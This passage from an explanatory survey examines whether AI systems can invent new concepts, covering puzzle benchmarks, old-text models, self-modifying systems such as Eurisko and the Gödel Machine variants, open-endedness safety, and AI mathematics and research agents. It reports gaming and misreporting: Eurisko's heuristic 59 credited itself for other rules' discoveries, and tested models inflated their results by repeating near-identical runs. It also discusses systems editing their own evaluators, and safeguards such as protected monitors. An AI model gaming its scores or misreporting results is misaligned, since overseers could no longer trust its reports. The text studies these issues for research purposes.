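Larger puzzles chain several hidden sets together or start with more data. Shi and colleagues defined the obvious answers with Kan extensions, a tool from category theory that gives two standard ways to complete a partial structure. They checked that the extra rules exclude both completions and leave exactly one structure, apart from the names of its elements.

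The researchers gave 14 models puzzles from a collection of 259. They also ran puzzles without the extra rules to check whether a model tended towards the obvious answer. Control puzzles had rules that made the obvious answer correct, so a model couldn't do well on everything by always avoiding it. The table shows results for eight of the models on the nine basic chain puzzles, the only ones that the four commercial models at the top received.

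| Model | Obvious answer without the extra rules | Correct answer with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 97% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 71% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 78% | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3% | 0% |

In 13,300 attempts with the extra rules, models gave an excluded obvious answer only once. This is weak evidence by itself, because a wrong or unfinished answer also counts as avoiding the obvious one. The models in the first three rows provide much better evidence, since they had a clear default, almost always replaced it with the right structure, and passed every control. The last two models answer without reasoning first, and nearly always broke a rule. Several of the others often ran out of space. When Shi and colleagues gave four of them 50% more space, correct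 answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

The results count against the idea that models can't abandon a natural assumption. They are hardly evidence against Zahavy's main claim, because the rules that exclude the obvious answer come with the puzzle, and Zahavy already accepts that models can work from assumptions they are given. Einstein, by contrast, had no list of rules stating that space couldn't be flat. The puzzles also take little computation to solve, since a simple program checked every possible answer to each of six basic puzzles in about two seconds or less.

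Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a model can notice an anomaly and derive the rules from it, or whether it can choose the kind of object that counts as an answer. Their method would make these abilities difficult to test, because they can prove that a puzzle has one right answer only if they fix the rules and the range of answers in advance. If a model proposed its own terms, there would be no fixed answer to check against, and a grader would have to judge whether the terms were any good.

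### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers could test whether a model can invent new concepts by withholding ones that people have already discovered. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that models only appear to perform abduction, because they learned from texts in which people had already explained things. Hassabis's test would also address this objection, because the model couldn't copy an explanation that nobody had written when its training data ended.

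The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried something close to this. 张 reports that Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900, then gave it descriptions of physical results that Einstein and others later explained. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation, but it didn't develop the idea, and in most cases it failed. Hla even gave it the elevator thought experiment, so the model had a description of the imagined experience that Zahavy considers essential, but it still didn't find the theory.

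These models are so weak, however, that their failures reveal little about stronger ones. A modern model equally poor at school science wouldn't be expected to discover relativity either. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on multiple-choice questions from school science. A model with a cutoff of 1900, apparently Hla's, got 37% right, and the paper's own 1913 model got 43%. GPT-2 XL (2019) got 51%, and a small modern model got 77%. Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, but that accounts for only part of the gap.

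Collections of old texts can also contain later knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. The model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably because some documents had the wrong date or a modern introduction. Later training can add more modern knowledge, since the developers used modern models to train it to hold a conversation. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by training their model only on answers whose words came from the old documents, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". A few leaked pages about relativity could ruin Hassabis's test, because the model would then be reproducing the theory from its training data.

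Smaller discoveries would make a better start. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions such as the helicopter and photocopying, as well as Turing machines. They have already shown their models a few example programs in Python, a programming language that did not exist in 1930, and asked for new ones. The correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows some grasp of how to reverse an operation, though people had supplied the language and the task.

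They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Even the best model trained only on old text may therefore remain far behind the strongest models of late 2026, so its failure to find general relativity would be weak evidence about what those models can do. If it succeeded and nobody could find a leak of later knowledge into its training data, Zahavy's claim would be false.

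## Systems that rewrite their own code and evaluators

A system that invents concepts needs rules for which ones to keep, and if those rules never change, it may discard its best ideas. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began building in 1976, was an early attempt to let a program revise such rules.

### Eurisko and AM

Eurisko, the program described in Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), worked with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding and judging ideas. It stored each heuristic in the same way as any other concept, with a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000, so heuristics could modify other heuristics. Eurisko once tried to generalise a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It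 tracked how well these rules performed, and one that it kept forbade making that replacement in a heuristic's conditions.

Eurisko's best-known success was in the war game Traveller, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. It won the American championship in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. It won largely by finding loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100 and did no damage. Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of computing, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited the first win 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

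Eurisko's own scoring had a loophole too. One of the first heuristics it wrote, number 59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat eventually found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, wrote that the heuristic had "learned how to cheat". Preventing this was hard because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't modify it.

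Lenat had built Eurisko because its predecessor, AM (Automated Mathematician), eventually produced few good concepts. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and reached arithmetic. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. But after about 200 discoveries, AM started defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. According to Johnson, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

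Lenat first blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets, not numbers. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, describes AM's failure to find new heuristics as its apparent limit. Lenat's later diagnosis also explains why AM had worked at all. AM defined each concept by a short LISP program and made new concepts by changing the program. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" defines a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. LISP is so closely tied to mathematics that small changes to short programs often produced good mathematics. This happened less and less as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

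Heuristics suited this method even less, since some ran to more than a page of code. In Eurisko, Lenat split them into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Changes then often produced useful heuristics again. Eurisko could also add new kinds of parts, and did so about once for every seven heuristics it found. It could therefore extend the language its heuristics were written in, though Lenat had designed most of it.

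### The Gödel Machine's demand for proof

Eurisko could adopt a new heuristic after a few good results. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later proposed PowerPlay, set a much stricter condition. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its software includes a problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms describing the hardware, the software, the environment and the goal. The goal is a utility function $u$, such as expected future reward. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

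$$u(\text{switch to it now})>u(\text{keep running the current program})$$

The right-hand side of this comparison includes the value of the chance that the current program, if it keeps running, may find a better rewrite later, so a proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. Some proofs could be easy. If a change would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and take almost no time to make, the machine may be able to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility.

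The machine may rewrite any of its software. *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's history and prospects, adds that the machine may destroy its own proof searcher if it has proved that this helps. The user chooses the original utility function. Because the axioms that state it are part of the software, a rewrite could change them too, but only after the machine has proved that the change is good according to the old function.

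Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some truths have no proof within a given set of axioms, and limited computing time keeps the machine from finding many other proofs. With today's AI the problem is more basic, because nobody knows how to prove whether a change will help. For example, a new testing tool might seem certain to help a programming agent but could confuse the agent instead.

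### Tests instead of proofs

For that reason, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple programming agent, which runs on a language model and has two tools. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chances and existing children lower them, but every agent has some chance.
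2. The parent reads the logs of its own test, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to make a child.
3. The child attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects. The original agent solved 20%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. A child scored lower than its parent twice in the best agent's line of descent, so a search that kept only improvements would have lost that line. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the changes.

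Part of the measured gain is luck, because the search picks the highest of many noisy scores. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, another programming benchmark, the best agent from a second run scored 38.0%, but it scored only 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both. The agent evolved on SWE-bench provides better evidence, because Polyglot had played no part in its evolution. It scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

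An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges a parent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, give the formula as

$$\text{CMP}(a)=\frac{S_a^C}{S_a^C+F_a^C}$$

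where $S_a^C$ and $F_a^C$ are the numbers of tasks that the clade of agent $a$ has passed and failed. Suppose one agent passes 10 of 20 tasks and its descendants pass 30 of 100, for a CMP of 33%. Another passes only 8 of 20, but its descendants pass 55 of 100, for a CMP of 53%. The search will usually favour the second agent as a parent despite its lower score.

Both systems assume that an agent that gets better at programming will also get better at modifying itself. This makes sense for programming agents, but getting better at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily make an agent better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) deals with this by combining two agents in one program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent writes new versions of the whole program, including itself. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), these programs developed a lasting memory and ways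 of tracking their own performance, which nobody had specified. On paper review and on designing rewards for robots, the gains almost disappeared when the researchers removed either the self-improvement or the open-ended exploration.

| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Concepts, heuristics, kinds of parts and, with poor results, its own control code | The small protected part |
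| Gödel Machine | All its software | The hardware and the need for a proof under the utility function then in force |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its prompts, tools and workflow | The language model's weights, the tests, the archive rules and the choice of parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The tests and the clade-based choice of parents |
| HyperAgents | The code of the task agent and of the meta agent | The evaluation criterion |

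*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls the systems in the last row "fully open-ended". That seems too generous, because these systems can change their improvement procedure but not the standard that defines an improvement.

### The verifier gap

Cao and Yang, who described the vocabulary gap, call the corresponding problem with standards the verifier gap. Today's evaluator may be unable to measure the value of a new concept, because some of that value appears only in questions and methods that the concept makes possible. Before biologists had the concept of a gene, for example, they could not have counted finding out which chromosome a gene was on as progress.

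Cao and Yang distinguish the verifier gap from slow or expensive testing. A new drug may need years of trials, but researchers know in advance what would count as success, so a system that waited long enough would get the answer. With the verifier gap, waiting doesn't help unless the evaluator also changes.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine can reward changes whose benefits come late, because it scores an agent by what its descendants achieve. But those descendants are evaluated on the same tests. If an agent invents a notation that makes programs easier for people to understand, that benefit alone won't raise the clade's score. The notation would also have to help descendants pass more tests eventually.

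The distinction is less sharp in some of Cao and Yang's examples. The concept of entropy helped engineers understand the limits of steam engines, but they already cared about efficiency. An evaluator that rewarded efficiency over a long enough period could have detected some of the concept's value without adopting a new standard. The distinction is clearest when a concept changes what people want to know or do.

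Cao and Yang suggest that AI may need populations of explorers that keep apparently useless concepts until a use turns up, as science does when many researchers follow their curiosity. The Darwin Gödel Machine does a little of this by keeping low-scoring agents in its archive, but it still uses the old tests to choose which of them to build on.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluator

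Iacob and colleagues let the evaluator evolve during the search. They named their system after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which says that a species has to keep adapting because its competitors are evolving too. Each entry in its archive is a workspace of code containing agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge the results, and a meta-agent that edits the code of all of them. In one experiment the agents wrote scientific papers and the evaluators reviewed them. The search ran in periods called epochs:

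1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one reviewer, which judges the papers of every writer until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agents edit existing workspaces to make new ones. This produces new writers and new reviewers, which are the challengers.
3. The system tests the challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of papers with known accept or reject decisions.
4. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the frozen reviewer if it has a higher score on the anchor. A tie leaves the old reviewer in place.
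5. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the writers, the papers and all other scores, and a new epoch begins.

The anchor for graders of olympiad proofs is a set of marks given by people, and the anchor for code reviewers is a set of code changes with known verdicts. To avoid promoting a reviewer that was just lucky, the system ranks reviewers by a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of the probability distribution for their accuracy. A reviewer right on 9 of 10 papers gets about 0.64, while one right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73.

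The erasure in the fifth step prevents the system from mixing two standards. If a lenient reviewer had accepted 80% of one writer's papers and a strict one had accepted 40% of another's, we couldn't tell from those rates which writer was better. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, so the new reviewer had little influence. Judging everything again after each evaluation would take a great deal of computation, so the system re-scores old work only when it needs to and leaves longer and longer gaps between replacements.

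### What the changing evaluators achieved

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, the system used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to evolve a programming agent and a code reviewer together. The search still used executable tests, but also used the reviewer's assessment of each piece of code. The agent passed 82.1% of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for an agent evolved with a fixed evaluator. GPT-6 Astra with a basic set of tools passed 68.8% at the same low reasoning effort.

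The test probably had only 28 tasks, since all the scores reported for the two evolved agents are multiples of 1/28. The difference between 82.1% and 75.0% would then be two tasks. The new agent also led at medium effort (85.7% to 78.6%) and at high effort (85.7% to 82.1%). The gain may have come about because programmers and reviewers share much of their code, so an improvement made for one can help the other. In this run, 83% of the accepted edits changed shared code.

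For paper writing, four AI reviewers accepted an average of 21.8% of the papers from the fixed-evaluator search and 40.5% of those from the best writer in the new system. Finding that writer took about five times as much search, but acceptance was still 38.8% with nearly equal search, so the extra computation explains little of the gain. One of the four reviewers came from the new system itself, but the writer also did better with the other three. No human reviewers saw the papers, and the strictest AI reviewer accepted only 5% of the best writer's papers. The results show that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some it hadn't evolved with, but its papers may not be better.

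The results for olympiad proofs are more mixed. The evolved proof writer scored an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search and 4.07 for a hand-designed system. But the hand-designed system earned full marks on 55.0% of the gradings, compared with 48.3% for the evolved one. The differences are within the margin of error.

Iacob and colleagues also corrected a bias towards machine-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones, which resembles the self-preference found in other AI judges. In the new system, when a new reviewer replaced an old one, the machine-written papers the old one had accepted became test cases, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. The search then produced a reviewer that accepted 29% to 31% of the machine-written papers and 32%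 of the papers in the labelled collection.

Equal rates aren't necessarily fair, because the two groups of papers may differ in quality. The correction also rewarded reviewers for rejecting every paper in the set, good or bad. It made the reviewer stricter than the people who had labelled the collection, who had accepted half of it. The stricter reviewer agreed with their decisions 80% of the time, less often than the lenient reviewer did.

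### How far the standards can move

The evaluators can change a lot. One grader, for example, wrote its own marking scheme. But when the anchor alone decides replacements, a new evaluator has to agree with the existing labels at least about as well as the old one did. If $Q(e)$ is evaluator $e$'s true score on the anchor and every estimate of such a score is within $\eta$ of the truth, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}})\ge Q(e_{\text{old}})-2\eta$$

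If the estimates are accurate to within two percentage points, for example, a reviewer that agrees with the labels 80% of the time can't be replaced by one that agrees less than 76% of the time.

This protects the search against a reviewer that accepts everything, but it also means that a reviewer with better judgement than the people who made the decisions could lose to one that copies their mistakes. If those people had rejected papers for introducing an unfamiliar concept, a reviewer that recognised the concept's promise would lose points. The system therefore doesn't close the verifier gap. Iacob and colleagues accept that labelled data may limit how good an evaluator can become, and they offer the extra test cases as a way past that limit. But people also chose those cases and decided that a good reviewer should reject them.

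Labels also don't directly test how a reviewer judges work unlike the labelled examples. Two reviewers with the same score on the anchor could disagree completely about a new kind of paper, and the system would have no basis for choosing between them. Standards can therefore change more freely for unfamiliar kinds of work, where an open-ended system would spend much of its time and where mistakes are hardest to notice.

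This is real progress on the third premise of the case against generative AI, that a system's standards come from outside. Here a standard forms inside the search and changes for a reason. But it always changes to agree with decisions that the system can't question, and the scoring code is also fixed.

### Gaming the score

Developers may have good reasons not to give generative AI standards of its own, though critics treat the lack of them as a defect. A system that searches for high scores also tends to find flaws in the scoring, as Eurisko did in the game Traveller and in its own records. Letting the system edit its evaluator would allow the target to change, but it would also give the system another way to raise its score without doing better work.

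The Red Queen Gödel Machine reduces this risk by requiring each new evaluator to do well on the anchor. But a good score on labelled papers isn't enough. The lenient paper reviewer agreed with the labels more often than the corrected reviewer did, yet it still judged machine-written work too generously. The researchers found the problem by comparing acceptance rates, then changed what the search rewarded.

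Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could make a problem worse over many generations. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and limited network access, and recorded every change so that they could review and undo it. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour. They also suggest including a part that can evaluate and stop the rest of the agent, and that the agent can't modify. This is close to Lenat's remedy for heuristic 59, which was protected code that could stop heuristics from claiming false credit. That code did nothing about the loopholes in Traveller's rules, so a protected evaluator still has to measure the right thing.

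### The risks of open-endedness itself

In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the danger of open-ended systems follows from the definition of open-endedness. They reason that because Hughes and colleagues' definition requires a system to keep producing harder-to-predict artifacts, nobody can be sure in advance that those artifacts will be safe.

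The formal part of this argument proves less than that. An observer who cannot predict an artifact may still know some of its properties. Nobody could predict AlphaGo's strategies, but they all consisted of legal moves on a board. The argument is much stronger for a system that designs chemicals or runs its own software, because its surprising results can do harm.

Their other concerns don't depend on the definition:

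- A safety test may soon be out of date, because the system's goals and abilities keep changing.
- Parts that are safe separately may behave badly together.
- Small early changes can have large effects later, which makes a failure hard to reproduce or trace to its cause.
- People may get used to what the system produces, so that it changes their values when it was supposed to follow them.
- It may be unclear who is responsible for behaviour that nobody designed.

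The Darwin Gödel Machine's record of its changes helps with tracing failures, but knowing the order of the edits doesn't show what caused the harm. Sheth and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which a system can't be fast, novel and safe at once. They support this with examples such as drug discovery, where careful checks slow the work. The trade-off seems a reasonable rule of thumb, but they don't show that it always holds.

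Sheth and colleagues propose several safeguards. Monitors that need little compute could check every artifact and pass suspicious ones to more capable models or to people. Developers could limit how complex each new artifact may be, or how far it departs from earlier ones, so that people have time to understand it. Some rules could stay fixed, and the system could try risky actions in a simulation first. They also suggest a second open-ended system that evolves alongside the main one and judges its safety. That overseer would be another changing evaluator, so it would need something like the Red Queen Gödel Machine's anchor, but there may be no labelled examples of dangers that nobody has seen.

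They acknowledge the opposing view that strict safeguards would hold back innovation and that current systems are too weak to do much harm. The claim that systems are too weak has become less convincing since they wrote. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent solved a fifth of its SWE-bench tasks. A year later, evolved agents passed about four-fifths of a set of long engineering tasks.

### Accepting some misalignment

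van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the claim that no developer can fully align an open-ended system with human values. Their subject is robots that keep learning throughout their lives. Somebody would have to choose whose values count and which of them take priority, and those values will change. The robot might also fail to learn them with all their exceptions. A robot that made its own moral judgements wouldn't solve the problem, because it might reach different conclusions from people.

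They therefore ask when misalignment is acceptable, and compare the problem to building a playground. Children will sometimes fall, so the builders limit the height and put soft ground underneath. Similarly, the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions has to meet three conditions. It must be limited, which depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it could hurt and whether it is reversible, so a low probability doesn't make a catastrophe acceptable. It must be justified to the people who bear it, since a small risk can still fall unfairly on workers or vulnerable users. And people must be able to reassess it when circumstances change.

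This argument allows machines different amounts of freedom in different cases, rather than letting them pursue whatever goals they like. A music program that comes to prefer harsher chords than its users do causes little harm, and they can switch it off. An agent that comes to treat its safety checks as obstacles may cause serious harm that is hard to undo. A developer could therefore let the music program revise its taste but not let the agent revise its safety checks.

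van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in stages. Developers first make a robot's abilities clear from its form and match it to a suitable setting. They then test what it has learned in public places before allowing it into private homes, and can stop or go back at any stage. The researchers compare this to living with animals, which are unpredictable but only within limits set by their bodies, their past and their surroundings.

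The comparison works less well for software that rewrites itself. A dog can't redesign its body, but the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine gave themselves new tools. An assessment of what such an agent can do may therefore be wrong after its next edit. Its developers would have to repeat the assessment after every major change and keep the means of reversing the change out of the agent's reach.

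## What AI research agents show

A researcher has to choose a question, judge whether the results answer it, and sometimes invent the terms needed to state it. Research therefore tests several premises of the case against generative AI at once. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but well-funded agents working on ordinary machine learning questions wrote papers that experts rejected.

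### A ladder of four levels

Cao and Yang rank systems by "innovation autonomy", which is how much of the framework of a search the system can change for itself.

| Level | Concepts | Evaluator | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed | People judge the answers, with no automatic loop | Chat assistants, basic agents with tools |
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed, but gives feedback on every attempt | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, theorem provers with checkers |
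| 2 | The system adds local concepts or searches among research ideas | Supplied from outside | DreamCoder, Stitch, the AI Scientist, autonomous laboratories |
| 3 | The system invents concepts and reuses them across subjects | The system builds and revises its own standards | None |

A system at level 3 must also notice what its current concepts can't explain and decide which of those gaps to pursue. In July 2026, Cao and Yang wrote that "the top rung is empty" and that the headline results came overwhelmingly from levels 0 and 1.

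The ladder ranks autonomy, not the difficulty or importance of a result. A system that proved a great theorem could still be at level 1 if people had supplied the problem, the language and the checker.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind built FunSearch to look for mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to score. One problem they used it on resembles the card game Set, in which players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in each feature. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such triple, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be when the cards have many features.

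FunSearch doesn't ask the model for a cap set. People write a program that goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each one that completes no triple with those already kept. The model only writes the function that sets the priorities:

1. FunSearch takes two earlier functions from its archive and asks the model for a better one.
2. It runs the whole program with the new function.
3. An evaluator checks that the result is a cap set and counts the cards. Programs that crash or break the rule drop out.
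4. The others join the archive, where a high score makes a function more likely to appear in a later prompt.

With eight features, this search found a cap set of 512 cards, beating the previous record of 496. Most of the model's suggestions were useless, but the evaluator could reject them in seconds.

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues built in 2025, uses the same kind of loop with stronger models. It edits longer programs and can optimize several scores at once. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

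In both systems, people supplied the problem, the evaluator and the concepts needed to state them. But an evolved program may contain an idea that nobody put there. When the FunSearch team read one of the evolved programs, they noticed an unexpected symmetry in the object it built and used that symmetry to find larger objects. The model had produced a useful idea, although people recognised it and decided how to use it.

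### The Navier–Stokes and Euler proofs

The velocity $u$ and pressure $p$ of a fluid that can't be compressed obey

$$\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u+\nabla p=\nu\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

where $\nu$ is the viscosity, or internal friction, and $f$ is an outside force. These are the Navier–Stokes equations. Without viscosity they become the Euler equations. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or can "blow up" after a finite time.

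On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and that the company checked the proof in the programming language Lean. The search took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). If every agent ran throughout, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent.

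OpenAI's proof in *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* is a good place to look for new concepts. It produces blowup without an outside force, using ripples that are tiny but steep. For example, $\sin(1000x)/1000$ never rises above 0.001, but its slope reaches 1, the same as for $\sin x$. The proof adds a small patch of such ripples, called a packet, to a smooth "parent" flow. The parent stretches and turns the packet until the packet produces a strong shear of its own. The combined flow then becomes the parent of the next packet.

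If $U_j$ is the flow after $j$ stages and $t_j$ the time when stage $j$ reaches its target, the construction ensures that

$$|\nabla U_j(t_j,0)|\to\infty,\qquad \sum_j \lVert U_j(0)-U_{j-1}(0)\rVert_{H^m}<\infty$$

for every fixed $m$. On the left, the velocity changes more and more steeply at the centre, and the times $t_j$ approach a finite limit. On the right, the packets are so small at time zero that infinitely many of them still add up to a smooth starting flow.

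Much of this has precedents, which OpenAI describes in the paper. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had used one layer of rotating fluid to amplify a smaller one, in an Euler flow with an outside force. Other researchers had proposed stacking waves, but their construction generally satisfied the equations only along a single path, so the resulting flow couldn't serve as the background for another wave. OpenAI's proof corrects each packet so that the whole flow is an exact solution, then shows that this flow can amplify the next packet.

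That is a substantial new construction made largely from known parts. The proof also introduces its own vocabulary of packets, parents and children. By Cao and Yang's test, a new concept must be useful enough across a family of problems to justify introducing it. These terms have so far helped with one problem. They may be useful elsewhere, but later work will have to show that.

People also influenced the choice of route, though how much is disputed. *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the mathematics blog Quomodocumque, describes earlier blow-up results by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were inspired by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and used language models to get the details right. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports Buckmaster's view that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is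 right, the agents may have received a valuable hint about where to search, but they still had to find the proof.

In November, the two mathematicians went further and proved, with heavy AI assistance, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations. Terence Tao describes both results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). In that collaboration, people chose the goal and worked on the argument alongside the models.

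### Exotic spheres and the Fourier transform

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, with no creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reports that Lean has checked the main result (*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

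Exotic spheres have been known since 1956, when John Milnor found examples in seven dimensions. The model constructed the objects, but people supplied the question and the criteria for an answer. Mathematicians have had almost no time to work out whether the construction contains an idea they can use elsewhere.

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into frequencies. For decades, the standard fast method has taken about $n\log n$ steps for a signal of $n$ numbers. On 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer, both for this task and for multiplying whole numbers, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 24 November it proved that the right answer for the Fourier transform, in the standard model of linear circuits, is about

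$$n\sqrt{\log n}$$

operations, and that no circuit of this kind can do better. Andreas Maier covers the result and its Lean proof in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026). For about a million numbers and logarithms to base 2, $n\log n$ is 21 million and the new count is 4.7 million, though this leaves out constant factors that could cancel the saving in practice.

Many people had believed that $n\log n$ was the best possible for multiplication, so the October results count against the idea that models can only repeat what experts expect. But they don't show a model choosing a new measure of success, because mathematicians had defined the circuits and decided to count operations long before.

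### What the Fields medallists said

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They consider solving a problem only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

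According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), Tao had described the danger before the announcement. He imagined a company that runs an enormous automatic search and keeps the process private. The company would solve the problem but add almost nothing to mathematics.

This is a practical case of Cao and Yang's verifier gap. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't measure how much anyone learns from it. The medallists mainly object to how companies choose and publish their work, which doesn't imply that the proofs contain nothing to understand. The Euler paper, for example, outlines its mechanism before the technical sections. It matters more here whether mathematicians can use the idea in other problems than whether the system understood it.

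### Agents on open questions

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper about it. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

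On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. At equal running time it achieved 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Owen's full report (2026) gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, which is no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If luck moves each run's score by about one point (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs of a useless change will score about 1.5 points too high on average. In their transcripts, the models identified the problem but went ahead anyway. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still didn't match its results, so some of the difficulty lies in carrying out an idea.

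Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left more room for judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

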